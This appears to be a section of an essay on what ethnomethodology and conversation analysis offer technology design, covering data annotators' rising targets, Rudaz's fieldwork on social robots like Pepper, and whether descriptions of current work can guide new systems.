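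The companies set daily targets, often by averaging how much a few annotators could do, and raised them once most people could keep up. One annotator's target went from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Correcting rejected work didn't count towards the target. People stayed late without extra pay to finish.

Annotators also found it hard to get anyone to listen. A client rejected one batch because the labels didn't separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction the instructions hadn't mentioned. An annotator pointed out that the distinction was useless where there was a fence, because the car would keep its distance from the fence anyway. His managers attributed his objection to laziness. Another annotator persuaded a client to add a magnifying-glass icon to its software, but no other annotator reported a similar success.

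Wang and colleagues conclude that annotation is "a systematic exercise of power". This is the researchers' category, since they also report that annotators rarely questioned the power of managers and clients, and it entered the analysis despite constant comparison. But the claim doesn't depend on what annotators thought about power. As with Dana's proposal to make the labellers read more, a researcher can check who sets the targets and who works the unpaid hours. The category would be an imposition only if Wang and colleagues said that annotators experienced their work as a power struggle, which they mostly don't do.

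A bigger gap between the findings and the proposals is that none of Wang and colleagues' proposals deals directly with rising targets. They recommend training in skills that annotators could use elsewhere, a real career path, talks and skill-sharing with engineers, and documentation that records how people produced a dataset. These suit the annotators' hopes for their careers. The obvious remedies for rising targets would be to fix the target for the length of a project, count corrections towards it and pay for overtime. Companies and clients would probably resist these more than a programme of talks.

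Later reforms have dealt with parts of the problem. In 2022, DeepMind said it had adopted guidelines developed with Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies. The guidelines include paying data workers at least a local living wage, testing tasks before launch, writing clear instructions and giving workers a regular way to communicate with the project. Such a test might have caught the problem with the dry grass. Chinese rules on algorithms, which Wang and colleagues had cited in draft, took effect in March 2022. They protect people whose work a platform schedules, but would do little for a salaried annotator whose team leader sets the target.

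### What got lost at a robot company

Even a good description can stop being useful before it reaches the product. Damien Rudaz, one of the researchers who recorded people talking to Pepper and ChatGPT, spent several years doing fieldwork in the robotics industry. *The (Ir)relevance of Ethnomethodology and Conversation Analysis for Technology Companies* (Rudaz, 2025) describes meetings and data sessions at a company that made social robots, where engineers and designers discussed whether close analysis of human conduct could help them program a robot to converse.

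In the thesis *How Do Robots Become "Social Robots"?* (2024), Rudaz aims to explain what went wrong in an encounter by using the features that the people in it treated as relevant. Rudaz could offer this practical knowledge to the company, but it "leaked out" as people turned it into user-experience reports.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A visitor starts asking the robot a question, stops because her child is pulling at her sleeve, and holds up a hand to show that she hasn't finished. The robot answers anyway. An analyst watching the video can point to the child and the raised hand, but writes in the report only that users sometimes pause mid-question and that the robot should wait two seconds longer. The change would help this visitor, but it would also delay the answer for everyone who had finished. The report leaves out how a person would have known that she hadn't.

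Rudaz found that many of the arguments between the engineers and the ethnomethodologist, which often seemed to be about method, were about whether anyone can put practical skills into words well enough to program them. He attributes the company's recurring difficulties largely to the assumption that an analyst can derive rules from a close study of people and then build them into a machine. He writes as an ethnomethodologist, and the engineers might say instead that his kind of analysis was hard to use.

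Even with better reports, the engineers would have been limited by their software. *Social robots as designed artifacts* (Rudaz, 2026) examines the programming tools at Aldebaran, the company that made Pepper. With these tools, it was hard to make Pepper say "uhh" naturally or carry on speaking after a silence. Rudaz attributes these difficulties to assumptions about what talking to a robot involves, rather than to unavoidable technical limits. Engineers tended to build whatever the tools made easy, so they could fully agree with an analysis and still produce a robot that did not reflect it.

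Pepper followed rules that people had written, while a language model learns many patterns of conversation from its training data, so companies have less need to turn an analyst's findings into rules. But Rudaz expects the assumptions in developers' tools to matter for newer chatbots too, and the recordings of ChatGPT's voice mode support him. The model could discuss almost anything, yet people still had to avoid accidentally triggering a reply.

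One way to lose less knowledge of the setting is for the analyst to work directly with the designers instead of writing them a report. *Practical Strategies for Integrating a Conversation Analyst in an Iterative Design Process* (2002) describes a team that was building an audio guidebook to encourage visitors to talk to each other. The team's conversation analyst had never worked with designers, and nobody else on the team knew conversation analysis. The analyst and the designer often did both the analysis and the design together. This resembles the first of Button and Dourish's three ways, learning from the ethnomethodologist in person. In the example of the visitor and her child, a designer working this way would have seen the raised hand on the video and could have asked whether the robot's camera might detect it. The drawback is that the company loses much of the knowledge when the analyst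 leaves.

### Can a description of present work say what to build?

The hardest objection to using ethnomethodology in design applies even if nothing gets lost. A perfect description of how people work today contains no instructions for a future system, and a critic can add that designers who rely on it may preserve bad habits.

People also adapt to new tools in ways that researchers can't predict by studying the old ones. Button and Dourish mention Heath and Luff's finding that looks and gestures lose much of their effect over a video link. Other researchers then found that people who used video regularly developed new ways to achieve the same things, so it would have been a mistake to give up on video calls because of the first finding.

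A description of a work setting can help designers anticipate the consequences of a choice. The Lancaster study showed that sorting the strips helped keep controllers' attention on each flight, so a designer who automates the sorting should find another way to do that. The study didn't show that controllers needed paper, and many now use electronic strips.

Bad practice is harder to judge. Procter and colleagues recall a study of a psychiatric clinic in California in the 1950s, where Garfinkel and Egon Bittner found that most patients' files lacked important information. The staff had good reasons for this. They wrote the files for colleagues who knew the patients and the clinic and could fill in the gaps. A designer who made every field compulsory might have got longer files that were no more useful to the staff. But the gaps also meant that outsiders who wanted statistics about the patients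 couldn't get them. We can't tell from Garfinkel's explanation of the gaps whether the clinic should have kept better records.

Ethnomethodologists set aside their views on how people should work while they describe a setting, but they can't do that when they make recommendations. An annotation company's quality checks work well by its own standards, since about 98% of labels are correct at delivery. A designer who only wanted to fit existing practice might write software that raised everyone's target automatically. Wang and colleagues recommend something else because they think annotators' careers and well-being matter too. They are right to be open about this, because they couldn't have reached that judgement just by coding their data.

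The Swedish trial illustrates what description can miss. Procter and colleagues explain very well how a second radiologist uses the first one's comment. A designer relying only on their account would probably have tried to preserve that exchange. In the group screened with AI, only one radiologist read most women's mammograms, yet screening found more cancers than in the comparison group, where two read them. The designers could have learned from close observation what they would lose by removing a reader, but they needed an experiment to find out whether the change was worthwhile.

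### Did anyone measure the results?

None of these studies measured the result of the changes it proposed. Suchman did not test a redesigned help system. The copier already had its large green start button when she did her research, and she has rejected the popular story that credits her with it. Procter and colleagues left the searchable record for future work, and Wang and colleagues say that nobody yet knew how new regulations and documentation would affect annotators.

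The print shop study comes closest, because the researchers could see what happened after the new software arrived. It is good evidence that ignoring how people work can cause serious problems. It doesn't show that a system designed with the workers' help would have done better, since the shop never had one.

An annotation company could test the effect of fixed targets cheaply by fixing the daily target for half of its teams, letting it rise for the others, and comparing accuracy, working hours and resignations after six months. A researcher should also spend time with the teams, because annotators with a fixed target might finish by three o'clock and keep quiet about it, expecting the company to raise the target as soon as it finds out.
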